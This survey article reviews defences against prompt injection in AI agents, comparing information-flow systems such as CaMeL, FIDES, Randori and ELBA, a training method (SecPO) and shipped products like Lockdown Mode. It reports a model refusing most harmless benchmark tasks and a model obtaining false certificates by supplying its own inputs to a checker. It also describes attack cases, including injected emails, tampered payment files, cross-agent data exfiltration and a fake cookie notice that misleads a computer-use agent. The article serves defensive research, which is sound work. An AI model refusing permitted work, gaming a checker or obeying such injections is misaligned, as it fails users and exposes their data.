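*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the separation with a request to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner's program fetches the emails, passes them to the quarantined model and sends the result to the colleague. If one of the emails contains an order to forward the inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model might try to obey, but it can only return text, and the program has no step that writes to a stranger. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, because the quarantined model writes it.

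The policies check the data that go into each action. One policy might block a bank transfer if the account number came from a web page. Another might block sending a document to somebody who isn't allowed to read it. When data are combined, the restrictions in all their labels apply. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cat may read one file, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may read a text that draws on both.

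The planner writes its program before any tool has run, so it needs a description of what each tool's output will look like. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, found that the standard tool descriptions omitted this information and that the agents needed fuller descriptions to be reasonably useful. Operators have to write these only once for each set of tools.

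*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes two ways in which CaMeL can leak secrets despite its guarantee. First, CaMeL marks a variable as secret if the program changes it after testing a secret value. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its old label, even though the lack of change also reveals the secret. Second, CaMeL retries failed programs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether a check blocked an attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Nobody has proved that CaMeL's interpreter tracks labels correctly, so its restriction is provable only if we assume it does.

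### The AgentDojo benchmark

Most of the measurements use AgentDojo, whose 97 user tasks cover an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. A program checks whether the agent achieved the user's goal. In the attack tests, AgentDojo plants an instruction in data the agent will read, and a second program checks whether the agent carried it out.

AgentDojo does not specify which data are trustworthy, so each research group has to decide, and its decision affects the measured loss. Costa and colleagues treated a type of data as untrusted everywhere if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. If one attack arrived in the body of an email, the body of every email counted as untrusted. A company that trusted emails from its own staff would block fewer tasks.

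### Banking tasks with CaMeL and Randori

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks, with and without its policy checks. They also tested their own agent, Randori. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, with 95% margins of error.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 | Qwen3.7-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% ± 23.4 | 70.8% ± 21.4 | – |
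| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% ± 26.6 | 37.5% ± 26.6 | – |
| Randori | 75.0% ± 18.9 | 64.6% ± 22.0 | 75.0% ± 20.0 |
| Randori without endorsement | – | 54.2% ± 23.3 | 62.5% ± 24.2 |

With GPT-5.2, the policy checks lowered CaMeL's completion rate by 29 points to 37.5%, a relative loss of 44%. The margins of error are wide enough to overlap (43–90% without the checks and 11–64% with them) because there are only 16 tasks, not because the agent's results varied between runs. With the checks, a margin of 26.6 points around 37.5% is possible only if six tasks succeeded in all three runs and the other ten failed in all three. Repeating the same tasks would therefore probably give a similar score, but a different set of banking tasks might not.

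The 29 points also leave out part of the loss, because CaMeL without its policy checks is not an unrestricted baseline. It still keeps the planner away from the data. In Costa and colleagues' tests, an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, a much older model, completed 98.8% of the banking tasks.

Randori runs on LLMbda, a small programming language that Garby and colleagues designed for agents. They proved in Lean that secret data in an LLMbda program cannot affect what an outsider sees, except through whether the program finishes. The proof also covers programs that a language model writes while the agent is running. The same theorem shows that untrusted data cannot affect anything labelled as trusted.

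These rules make it hard to retry a failed program. An error message from a real run may contain untrusted data, and a planner that read it could no longer produce a trusted program. Randori therefore has a practice phase, in which the planner tests and repairs its program on an invented bank account before the finished program runs on the real one.

Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planner can exempt data from the checks, so its 75% score does not show that agents can be provably protected without losing tasks. The score is also within the margin of error of CaMeL's score without checks, so the test does not establish that Randori is the more useful of the two.

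### Endorsement

In this exemption, called endorsement, the program relabels untrusted data as trusted so that the policy check allows it. In one of Garby and colleagues' examples, an agent sorts an incoming email into a category and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The check would normally block the reply because the category depends on untrusted text. If there are eight categories, an attacker who controls the email can influence the choice among them (three bits of information) but cannot insert any text. Endorsing the category is therefore fairly safe, but endorsing an account number copied from a file is much riskier because the attacker could supply any number.

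Garby and colleagues proved that an endorsement of this kind cannot expose secrets, whatever the attacker writes. But the program loses its protection against untrusted influence wherever it uses the endorsed data. Randori's planner writes its endorsements before it reads any outside data, so an injection cannot add one, but nothing prevents the planner itself from endorsing too much.

Without endorsement, Randori's task completion rate was 10 to 13 percentage points lower with the two models tested. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and act on what it finds, which is impossible if nothing in the file can become trusted. Even without endorsement, Randori completed 54.2% of tasks with MiMo-v2.5, compared with 37.5% for CaMeL with its checks on. The difference may come from the narrower set of policies.

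Endorsement made Randori less secure. It still resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks in testing, but many of those were easy to block. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the user's task would never call, so a fixed plan is usually enough to stop it. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, including both failures. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, Randori blocks this attack, but it also blocks the payment when the file has not been tampered with.

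A person, rather than the planner, can make the endorsement. Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called Prudentia that knows the policies and can ask the user to vouch for a document before the agent reads it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES, an earlier Microsoft agent, when neither could ask for help. It also reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. The user has to notice any injected instruction in the email, and the proof does not cover that judgement.

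The security of an approval also depends on what it covers. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) describes an assistant that needs Alice's permission to send each email. If Alice approves a reply and the software treats this as permission to send any one message, an injected instruction can send her private data first, which uses up the permission and blocks her reply. Tying the approval to the exact text of the message prevents this. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data are identical to the approved reply, but that is a far smaller leak.

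### Slack tasks with typed programs

Some systems let the agent read data before it writes code. Garby and colleagues cite early results for one such system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of the 21 Slack tasks without information-flow policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova have since reported results for newer models in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), and have renamed TypeGuard ELBA.

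ELBA's agents write programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows which outside effects it can have. A type checker rejects any program with forbidden effects before it runs. Some policies also require checks while the program runs. After an agent reads untrusted data, ELBA lowers the agent's permissions to those of the data's source, but the agent can still write more code and use any tools those permissions allow. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks the agents completed without and with the policies.

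| Model | ELBA | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 → 10 | 15 → 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 → 9 | 16 → 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16 → 10 | 17 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 14 → 8 | 13 → 4 |

With the policies on, ELBA completed 38% to 44% fewer tasks and CaMeL completed 63% to 71% fewer. ELBA still completed one and a half to two times as many tasks as CaMeL, so much of CaMeL's loss comes from its design rather than from the aim of stopping injections. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls a model again whenever it must respond to new data.

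With the policies switched off, all four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack in the benchmark, which left no room for the policies to improve security. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a worst case, in which any part of the agent that read an injection was forced to obey it. In this simulation, the agents resisted 58–85% of attacks without policies, depending on the model, and all of them with policies. The share of user tasks completed during these attacks fell from 67–76% without policies to 40–48% with them.

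A narrower policy can make an agent more useful. Zhou and colleagues gave an agent 100 requests for bibliographies and allowed it to cite only records it had fetched from a computer science database. None of its 925 citations had a false author, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong and made about four times as many model calls. The restriction suits this task well because it blocks invented entries, which users never want in a bibliography.

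### Why the tasks fail

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft separately measured how much an agent loses from hiding data and from checking policies. Their agent, FIDES, plans one step at a time. It stores untrusted results in named variables that the planner can pass to tools without reading. The planner may open a variable, but the system then treats everything the planner does next as untrusted. The table gives completion rates for GPT-4o.

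| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on the data | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

Averaged over the four settings, the task completion rate of FIDES with its checks was 34 points lower than the ordinary agent's. About 24 of those points came from hiding the data and 11 from the checks. GPT-4o often made mistakes that the guarantee did not cause, such as mixing up variable names or making needless calls. In one Slack task, it asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the untrusted list then blocked its later steps.

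Other failures are unavoidable under the policy. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of actions works for all possible data. "If an email asks for a meeting, put it in my calendar" is data-dependent because the agent must read the emails to know whether to act, whereas "Summarise my emails and send the summary to Bob" always needs the same steps. FIDES can reduce the problem by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question. The planner then receives only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction, so a policy can safely allow it. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their AgentDojo tests.

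A yes-or-no question does not help when the user wants the agent to follow a document, such as a file that lists payments to make. Legitimate and injected instructions then arrive by the same route and have the same labels. An operator can block the task, accept the risk or ask a person. The CaMeL paper places this case outside the attacks the system is meant to stop.

Over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks, the two sets used to test Randori and ELBA, are data-dependent, compared with about a fifth of AgentDojo as a whole. The losses in those tests are therefore probably larger than they would be in ordinary office work. On workspace tasks, where few steps depend on the data, FIDES lost 16 points in total, 4.5 of them from the checks.

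Dongol proves that if, before the agent first reads untrusted data, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use, then an injection cannot reveal anything that the task itself would not. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that secrets do not affect whether the model obeys it. An agent that only summarises loses nothing under this rule, but an agent can no longer read an email and then reply to it. Commercial "lockdown" settings, which switch off risky tools, rely on a similar idea.

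Completion rates can overstate how well an agent did its tasks. One banking task asks the agent to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES sometimes passed this task because GPT-4o treated a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. The policy allowed the change because GPT-4o had not read the description, which is untrusted text.

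### Agents that operate a computer

Fixing a plan in advance is harder for an agent that controls a mouse and keyboard, because it normally looks at the screen before every click, and a web page shown there may contain an injection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this setting. A planner without access to the screen writes a complete program with branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. A separate vision model examines the screen and identifies which case applies.

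These programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. In any one run, the agent uses only about half of the steps.

Foerster and colleagues tested the system on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That is 62 of 109 tasks, counting a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the agent completed 31 tasks, or 28%. The 109 tasks appear to be the ones that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection. It scored 37.7% on the benchmark, or 139 tasks, but 30 of those count as successes automatically, which leaves 109. If so, the protected agent failed 43% of the tasks that the unprotected model completed when given five attempts, and 72% when given one.

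Selecting tasks that the ordinary agent had already solved slightly exaggerates the loss, because that agent might fail some of them on a second try. But the ordinary agent was limited to 15 steps per task. Its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%, so a customer comparing the protected agent with the best available one would see a larger gap.

Foerster and colleagues also report a relative gain of up to 19% for small open models. UI-TARS, a model with seven billion parameters, improved by that much, from 24.4% to 29.0%. But the protected agent was allowed three attempts for the higher score. With one attempt, it would have scored 22.0%, slightly less than the unprotected model, even though a much stronger model wrote its plans.

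The protected agent used only 1.9 times as many tokens as the ordinary one. A version based on FIDES completed a similar number of tasks but used nearly 30 times as many tokens, because it resent the whole history to the planner at every step.

In return, the operator gets a weaker guarantee than CaMeL gives elsewhere. The planner's program fixes which actions are possible, but the instruction "click here" has no fixed meaning, so Foerster and colleagues could not write useful policies for it. They built an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The vision model labels it a cookie notice, the program runs its steps for closing one, and the click takes the agent to the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code, or asking a second model, did not reliably stop such attacks.

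### Training a model to resist injections

The alternative is to train the model to ignore injected instructions, which gives no proof of security but leaves the agent free to read and act. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers from before late October 2025, 37 on attacks and 41 on defences, and compared the defences' methods, protection and drawbacks. They then tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Those that control an agent's actions used up to three times as much computing as an undefended agent, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks. Text filters used less computing but failed against more sophisticated attacks.

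Wang and colleagues also argue that existing benchmarks contain too few tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads, which makes defences that hide data look more useful than they are. Their objection applies to AgentDojo's workspace and travel tasks, but much less to its banking and Slack tasks.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a training method from October 2026, came too late for the review. It starts with ordinary requests and their accompanying data, and adds an injected instruction to the data. It then trains the model to prefer the answer that the original model gave without the injection over an answer that obeys it. For each example, an attacking model tries up to 240 versions of the injection and keeps the most effective. Chen and colleagues generated these attacks against a small model and reused them to train a larger one, Qwen3.6-27B. The table gives the larger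 model's results before and after training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, tasks completed | 89.7% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, tasks completed | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDojo, standard attacks that succeeded | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, success within 800 adaptive attempts | 81.3% | 8.8% |
| DTaP, strong fixed attacks that succeeded | 50.8% | 7.6% |

The loss of usefulness is too small to detect. On AgentDojo, the trained model completed 88 of the 97 tasks, one more than the original. AgentDyn consists of tasks in which the data should change what the agent does next, so it includes the kind of work that is hardest for CaMeL and FIDES. The model's average on six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions also stayed at about 89%.

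SecPO's protection is incomplete. In the adaptive test, the attacker could revise an injection up to 800 times for each of 80 combinations of task and attack, and succeeded in about 7 of them. The true risk may be higher, because a new kind of attack could do better. When Meta-SecAlign, the best earlier defence of this type, was applied to the same model, 2.2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded, but 78.8% of the adaptive attacks did. Chen and colleagues tested SecPO against three adaptive methods that were not used in its training, which makes a failure on that scale less likely but does not rule it out.

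An operator whose agent drafts replies for a person to check gains little from giving up a third of the agent's tasks to stop the remaining attacks. For an agent that can move money unsupervised, attacks that succeed on one task in eleven are a serious threat, and a proof that covers payments may be worth the lost tasks. The operator can also use both methods by running a trained model inside a restricted system, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Neither method helps when the user tells the agent to follow instructions in a file that an attacker has altered. SecPO's definition of prompt injection excludes instructions that the user wants followed, and information-flow control can stop the attacker's payment only by refusing the real one too.

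## How the cost changes as the underlying model improves

An agent that has to plan before it reads anything depends on how well its model plans, so the same restriction might cause fewer failures with a better model. This is one meaning of the claim that restrictions reduce usefulness less as AI improves. The claim can also mean that a restricted model gets better as its developers make it larger, or that the best restricted system is catching up with the best unrestricted one.

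LipNeXt, a certified image classifier, became more accurate as its designers widened it, and private language models improve with more data and computing power, but both have stayed far behind ordinary models. Neither case shows whether a stronger model loses less usefulness when restricted, because the restriction is part of the training and there is no finished base model to compare. Testing this requires applying the same restriction to several models of different strengths.

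### Five models under one restriction

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* comes closest to such a test. It applies CaMeL to teams of agents that delegate work to each other. In CaMeL, a planner writes its program before any untrusted data arrives.

Protecting each agent separately does not fully protect a team of agents. In one test, a user asked a team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and the applicant database contained a hidden instruction. The database agent and the coordinator both kept to their plans because the text never reached their planners. But the coordinator pasted the summary into its request to a third agent, whose planner treats requests as orders from its user, so that agent also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker. The extended design, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a trusted instruction and a set of values that the receiving planner cannot read. Its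 interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

In the first benchmark, AssetOpsBench, a coordinator and four specialist agents handle industrial equipment. One task is to list the sensors on a chiller that could reveal an overheating compressor. The results cover 112 tasks, excluding 29 that were impossible because the data did not exist. The taxes below compare no protection with protection both within and between agents.

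| Model | No protection | Within agents | Within and between | Absolute tax | Relative tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 20.5 points | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 8.0 points | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 33.0 points | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 25.0 points | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 37.5 points | 58% |

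The second benchmark, MultiAgentDojo, divides the tools for AgentDojo's 97 tasks among two to four specialists and adds a coordinator. The division did not make the tasks harder for unprotected models, which averaged 71.7% on the new version and 71.0% on the original.

| Model | No protection | Within agents | Within and between | Absolute tax | Relative tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% | 16.5 points | 24% |
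| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% | 20.6 points | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% | 53.7 points | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% | 49.5 points | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% | 20.6 points | 74% |

GPT-5.5 and Flash-Lite each lose 20.6 points here, or 20 tasks. GPT-5.5 drops from 84 completed tasks to 64 and keeps 76% of them, while Flash-Lite drops from 27 to 7 and keeps 26%. Flash-Lite matches GPT-5.5 on absolute loss only because it had so few tasks to lose.

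Most of the loss comes from protecting the individual agents. On AssetOpsBench, protection between agents removed another 3.2 points on average, which the paper calls modest. On MultiAgentDojo, the average was 8.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.5.

### Do stronger models lose less?

The paper concludes that more capable models generally lose less performance under the restriction, though not in strict order of capability. The relative taxes support this, with GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 the two lowest on both benchmarks and Flash-Lite the highest.

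With only five models, however, the two rankings on AssetOpsBench would agree this closely about once in 15 times even if strength had no bearing on the tax. The order at the top is also uncertain. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 are almost equal without protection, and their absolute taxes differ by 12.5 points, but with 112 tasks the margin of error on that difference is about 14 points.

The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 is more convincing because both come from OpenAI and the differences are well outside the margin of error. The newer model's absolute tax is 25 points lower on AssetOpsBench and 33 points lower on MultiAgentDojo.

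The trend disappears if one counts failures instead. On AssetOpsBench, protection increases Fable 5's failures from 13 tasks to 36, a factor of 2.8, and Flash-Lite's from 40 to 82, a factor of 2.1. This ratio exaggerates the loss for a model that rarely fails, but it describes what a customer notices after turning the protection on.

According to the paper, Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in MultiAgentDojo, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its score fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%, a relative tax of 7%. But Fable 5 completed 67 of the 97 tasks without protection, so it cannot have refused 52 in that setting. The paper may have counted a task as refused if the model refused it in any of the three settings, which would fit the figures. If so, excluding those tasks hides part of the loss, because completions among them fell from 26 to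 13. The 24% tax across all 97 tasks is the safer figure to use.

The experiment also left out CaMeL's policies on what data may go into which action, so it measures only the loss from planning without seeing the data. When Garby et al. and Zhou et al. turned those policies on, CaMeL failed many more tasks even with recent models, so strong models have not eliminated the loss from the policies.

### Planning for what the agent cannot see

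Most of the failures in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* happened because the program had no branch for something the agent learned only while running it. An ordinary agent can read an unexpected result and change its plan. In several AssetOpsBench tasks, a specialist could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the coordinator's program continued without detecting the substitution. In the chiller task, Fable 5 wrote a program that would send the second specialist a simpler request if the first one returned an error. Anticipating such problems is a skill, so better models are plausibly better at it.

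An older result fits this explanation. Costa and colleagues ran their agent FIDES on GPT-4o and on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Without policy checks, FIDES was 23.7 points behind an ordinary agent with GPT-4o and 6.3 points behind with o1. With the checks on, it completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1.

The same work suggests that a better model could raise FIDES's score on AgentDojo only to about 79%. About 20 of the 97 tasks require steps that depend on untrusted data, and FIDES would score 79% if it completed every other task and none of these. A higher score would require changing the policy, for example by letting the planner see yes-or-no answers or by asking a person.

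Foerster and colleagues tested three models as computer-operating agents in a protected system. The small model UI-TARS, the larger OpenCUA-32B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 39, 40 and 41 of the same 60 tasks within five attempts, which is practically no difference. The first-attempt results seem to contradict the trend, because UI-TARS solved 42% of the tasks it had previously solved alone, while OpenCUA-32B solved 29% of its own and Claude 28%. But Claude had solved 109 tasks alone and UI-TARS only 60, so Claude's list probably included harder ones. The three models also only read the screen in the protected system, while a separate model wrote the plans.

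The choice of planner made a large difference. Foerster and colleagues tested nine planners on 17 tasks, with five attempts at each task and UI-TARS reading the screen. GPT-5 completed 12 tasks, Grok-4 completed 10, and the others completed between 4 and 6. GPT-5.1 completed only 6, although it is newer than GPT-5. GPT-5's lead came from later attempts, since it completed 3 tasks on the first attempt, while Grok-4 and Gemini 3 Pro each completed 5. The Gemini models and Claude tended to write nearly the same plan each time, so further attempts helped them less. These rankings are rough because there were only 17 tasks, but they give little reason to expect each new model to do better under the restriction.

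Engineering can reduce the loss of usefulness as much as a better model can. With a generic prompt, the protected UI-TARS agent completed 11 of its 60 tasks within three attempts. It completed 35 after Foerster and colleagues gave the planner instructions for handling common obstacles and a way to check its guesses about the screen. Differences between systems from different years therefore reflect both better models and better designs.

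*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on command-line agents. When attacks were present, the check lowered task completion by 42% for GPT-4o-mini, 14% for Qwen2.5-14B and 10% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It slightly raised completion for Gemma-3-12B, the weakest of the four models. These results are weak evidence about provable restrictions, because the check left out CaMeL's separation of planning from reading and did not measurably reduce successful attacks.

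### Designs that a physics program must approve

A stronger model can also get more of its work past a fixed checker, as rising success rates for program proofs have shown. Vyas and Stoev (2026) tested this outside software in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*. In their system, a language model proposes a physical design and ordinary code checks it against the relevant equations. The tasks include sizing a drone's rotors, choosing a DNA strand that stays stable at a given temperature and setting the cutoff frequency of an electrical filter. If the code rejects a design, it reports which requirement the design missed and by how much, and the model can try again. The system can also report that a goal is impossible or outside its competence.

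Vyas and Stoev wrote 50 feasible design goals. Without the checker, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B did equally well, each producing valid designs for 26 of them. With it, Gemini obtained certificates for 44 and Llama for 33. Llama often read the checker's correction and wrote down the right value but didn't resubmit the design. On electrical filters, Llama succeeded 5 times out of 10, while Gemini succeeded every time.

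The unchecked models received no feedback, so the improvement over 26 does not mean that the restriction has a negative tax. A proper baseline would give them the same feedback and let them release any design. The goals are also Vyas and Stoev's own. The 95% intervals for the two certification rates overlap slightly, at 76–94% and 52–78%.

Neither model obtained a false certificate under the final design, but an earlier version of the checker was easy to fool because it let the model supply the quantities that the checker was supposed to verify. One goal was to confirm a figure that was impossible given the stated masses of two orbiting bodies. Gemini could substitute masses that did produce the figure, and the checker then approved the calculation because it was correct for the substituted masses. Ten of 15 trials on three goals of this kind ended in a false certificate. The final version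 reads the masses from the goal and calculates the result itself.

Across the 25 impossible goals, the earlier checker issued two false certificates to Gemini and one to Llama 3.3 70B. It issued none to Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that never reached a verdict on any goal. These numbers are tiny, but a model has to be able to complete a submission before it can exploit a loose specification, so a specification that seems adequate with a weak model may fail with a stronger one.

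### The gap to the best unrestricted model

A customer can choose any model, with or without protection. Among the five models in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the best unprotected score on AssetOpsBench is 88.4% (Fable 5) and the best protected score is 79.5% (GPT-5.5), a gap of 8.9 points. With only the three weaker models, GPT-4.1 and the two Gemini models, the gap is 30.3 points. On MultiAgentDojo, adding Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 narrows the gap from 51.6 points to 20.6.

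Some of this narrowing occurs because the benchmarks are too easy. Unprotected models already complete almost nine tasks in ten, so they have little room to improve, while protected ones have plenty. On harder tasks, a new model might gain more without protection than with it. The gap can also be expressed as a delay, by comparing a newer protected model with an older unprotected one. With protection, GPT-5.5 completes about as many AssetOpsBench tasks as GPT-4.1 does without it (79.5% and 81.2%), but on MultiAgentDojo it is still 12 points behind unprotected GPT-4.1.

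CaMeL has an advantage over certified image classifiers and private language models because it is software around the model, so an operator can put a new model into it as soon as one comes out. Developers have to train the other two under their restrictions, and a better ordinary model may be available by the time they finish.

### What the guarantee still prevents

Stronger models may lose less to a guarantee, but they may also benefit less from it, at least against familiar attacks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* ran 949 attacks on each model. Without protection, 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% against Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. Protecting each agent separately reduced the highest rate to 0.5%, and multi-CaMeL reduced every rate to zero. GPT-4.1 therefore lost 68% of its completed tasks in exchange for stopping more than a third of the attacks, while GPT-5.5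 lost 24% with no security gain that the benchmark could detect. Flash-Lite's attack success rate was also low, at 2.1%, but it completed few tasks and may have failed to carry out the attackers' instructions.

Rules on the order of an agent's actions show a similar pattern. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a program checks each proposed action against rules such as "open a file before reading it" and allows only compliant actions. Without enforcement, open-weight models followed the rules 38% of the time and frontier models 81%. Enforcement raised both to 100%, so it corrected far fewer violations by the frontier models.

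The low attack success rates of strong models understate the value of a guarantee against an attacker who adapts. AgentDojo's attacks are public and fixed, so newer models may resist them without resisting new ones. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested a recent model against a selection of existing attacks and against newly generated ones. Without a defence, none of the existing attacks succeeded, but 17.5% of the new ones did. CaMeL reduced that to 2.5%, with a task completion rate of only 27.5%. PromptArmor, a filter without a proof, allowed 7.5% of the attacks and kept the completion rate at 90%. On this test, CaMeL still left a recent model unable to complete most tasks, and its security advantage over the filter was fairly small.

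People who can revise their attacks do better still. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2026 competition in which attackers succeeded more than 8,000 times and defeated all 13 models, including frontier systems with their normal defences. In Nguyen and colleagues' own tests of 19 models, general ability was only weakly related to resistance to attack. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, had a correlation of −0.28 with the rate of successful attacks.

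Measured leak rates also depend on the length of the test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models against repeated attempts to extract secrets. One defence, which repeats the trusted instructions after the untrusted text, leaked in 0.4% of attempts over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277. Some models took longer to leak than others, but all three tested in the full campaign eventually leaked every secret. An output filter, which did not rely on the model to resist, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

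## What AI companies have shipped and what cost they accepted

Products provide different evidence from benchmarks because a company that sells a restricted system has to decide how much usefulness its customers will give up. Google requires a proved privacy guarantee for new Gboard models trained on users' typing. Anyone can download VaultGemma, which has the same type of guarantee but scores well below ordinary models. Most other protections on sale either enforce fixed rules that nobody has proved sufficient or rely on tests. Companies have tended to make protections optional when they substantially reduce usefulness and to apply the rest to everyone.

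### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting meant to prevent data theft through prompt injection by limiting how ChatGPT connects to the web and other services. An injected instruction can send private data to an attacker only if ChatGPT can contact the outside world, so the setting removes many of those connections and leaves the model unchanged. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it is meant for a small group of security-conscious users, such as executives, and most people do not need it. OpenAI offered it first to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

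OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the features that users lose when they turn the setting on. These include agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, and deep research, in which it compiles reports from many sources. ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, which may be out of date. It cannot download files to analyse them, and code that it writes in Canvas, its editing window, cannot use the network. Personal accounts also lose some financial and shopping features. Connected apps lose live access and the ability to make changes wherever these conflict with the protections. Memory, file uploads and image generation still work.

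How much usefulness a user loses therefore depends on the task. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can edit an uploaded letter just as well as before, but it can't book a train. On banking and messaging benchmarks, agents under information-flow control could still do roughly 30% to 60% of their tasks, whereas Lockdown Mode removes the agent altogether. The Next Web's news report *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* calls the trade-off significant because the agent and research features lose most of their value.

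OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as deterministic but warns that it does not guarantee that it will prevent data theft. Switching off live browsing closes one route whatever the model tries to do, but a guarantee would require a proof that no other route is open, and OpenAI has not published one. Connected apps are the most obvious gap. In workspaces managed by an organisation, Lockdown Mode does not automatically turn off every app, so the administrator has to decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing an app to write anything that an attacker might be able to see. Lockdown Mode also leaves network access unchanged in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and an instruction hidden in an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong.

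People with personal accounts can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This lets them give up features only when they handle sensitive material, but they have to recognise which chats are risky. In a managed workspace, an administrator applies the restriction by assigning a role, and a member who needs a blocked feature may have to ask the workspace owner to remove that role.

OpenAI made Lockdown Mode optional, which suggests that it expected most customers to reject such a large loss. It may also believe that most people face too little risk to justify even a small loss. Data on how many users turn the setting on, and how many turn it off again, would help distinguish these explanations, but OpenAI's two descriptions of Lockdown Mode include none.

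### Site lists and warning labels

Codex has a narrower restriction. A developer who gives it internet access can limit it to a list of approved sites and to certain types of request. Software outside the model enforces the list, so Codex cannot reach an unlisted site even if it obeys an injected instruction to do so. Codex also cannot do tasks that need an unlisted site, though the developer can add sites to the list or turn internet access on and off at any time. The list does not control what Codex reads on approved sites. A site where anyone can post may still contain an injection, and Codex's resistance to it depends on the model's training and other safeguards, which OpenAI has tested but not proven to work.

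OpenAI offers certain network features in ChatGPT, Codex and its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, with an "Elevated Risk" label. It acknowledges that the industry's protections do not yet fully address the risks of these features, and says that users should be able to decide whether to accept them. It plans to remove each label once the protections are good enough for general use. Because a label doesn't restrict a feature, it reduces usefulness only if it discourages people from using the feature.

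### Checking a chatbot's answers against a policy

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a protection that does include a proof. Its Automated Reasoning checks compare a chatbot's answers with a written policy, such as an employer's rules on leave or a bank's conditions for a mortgage. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the process:

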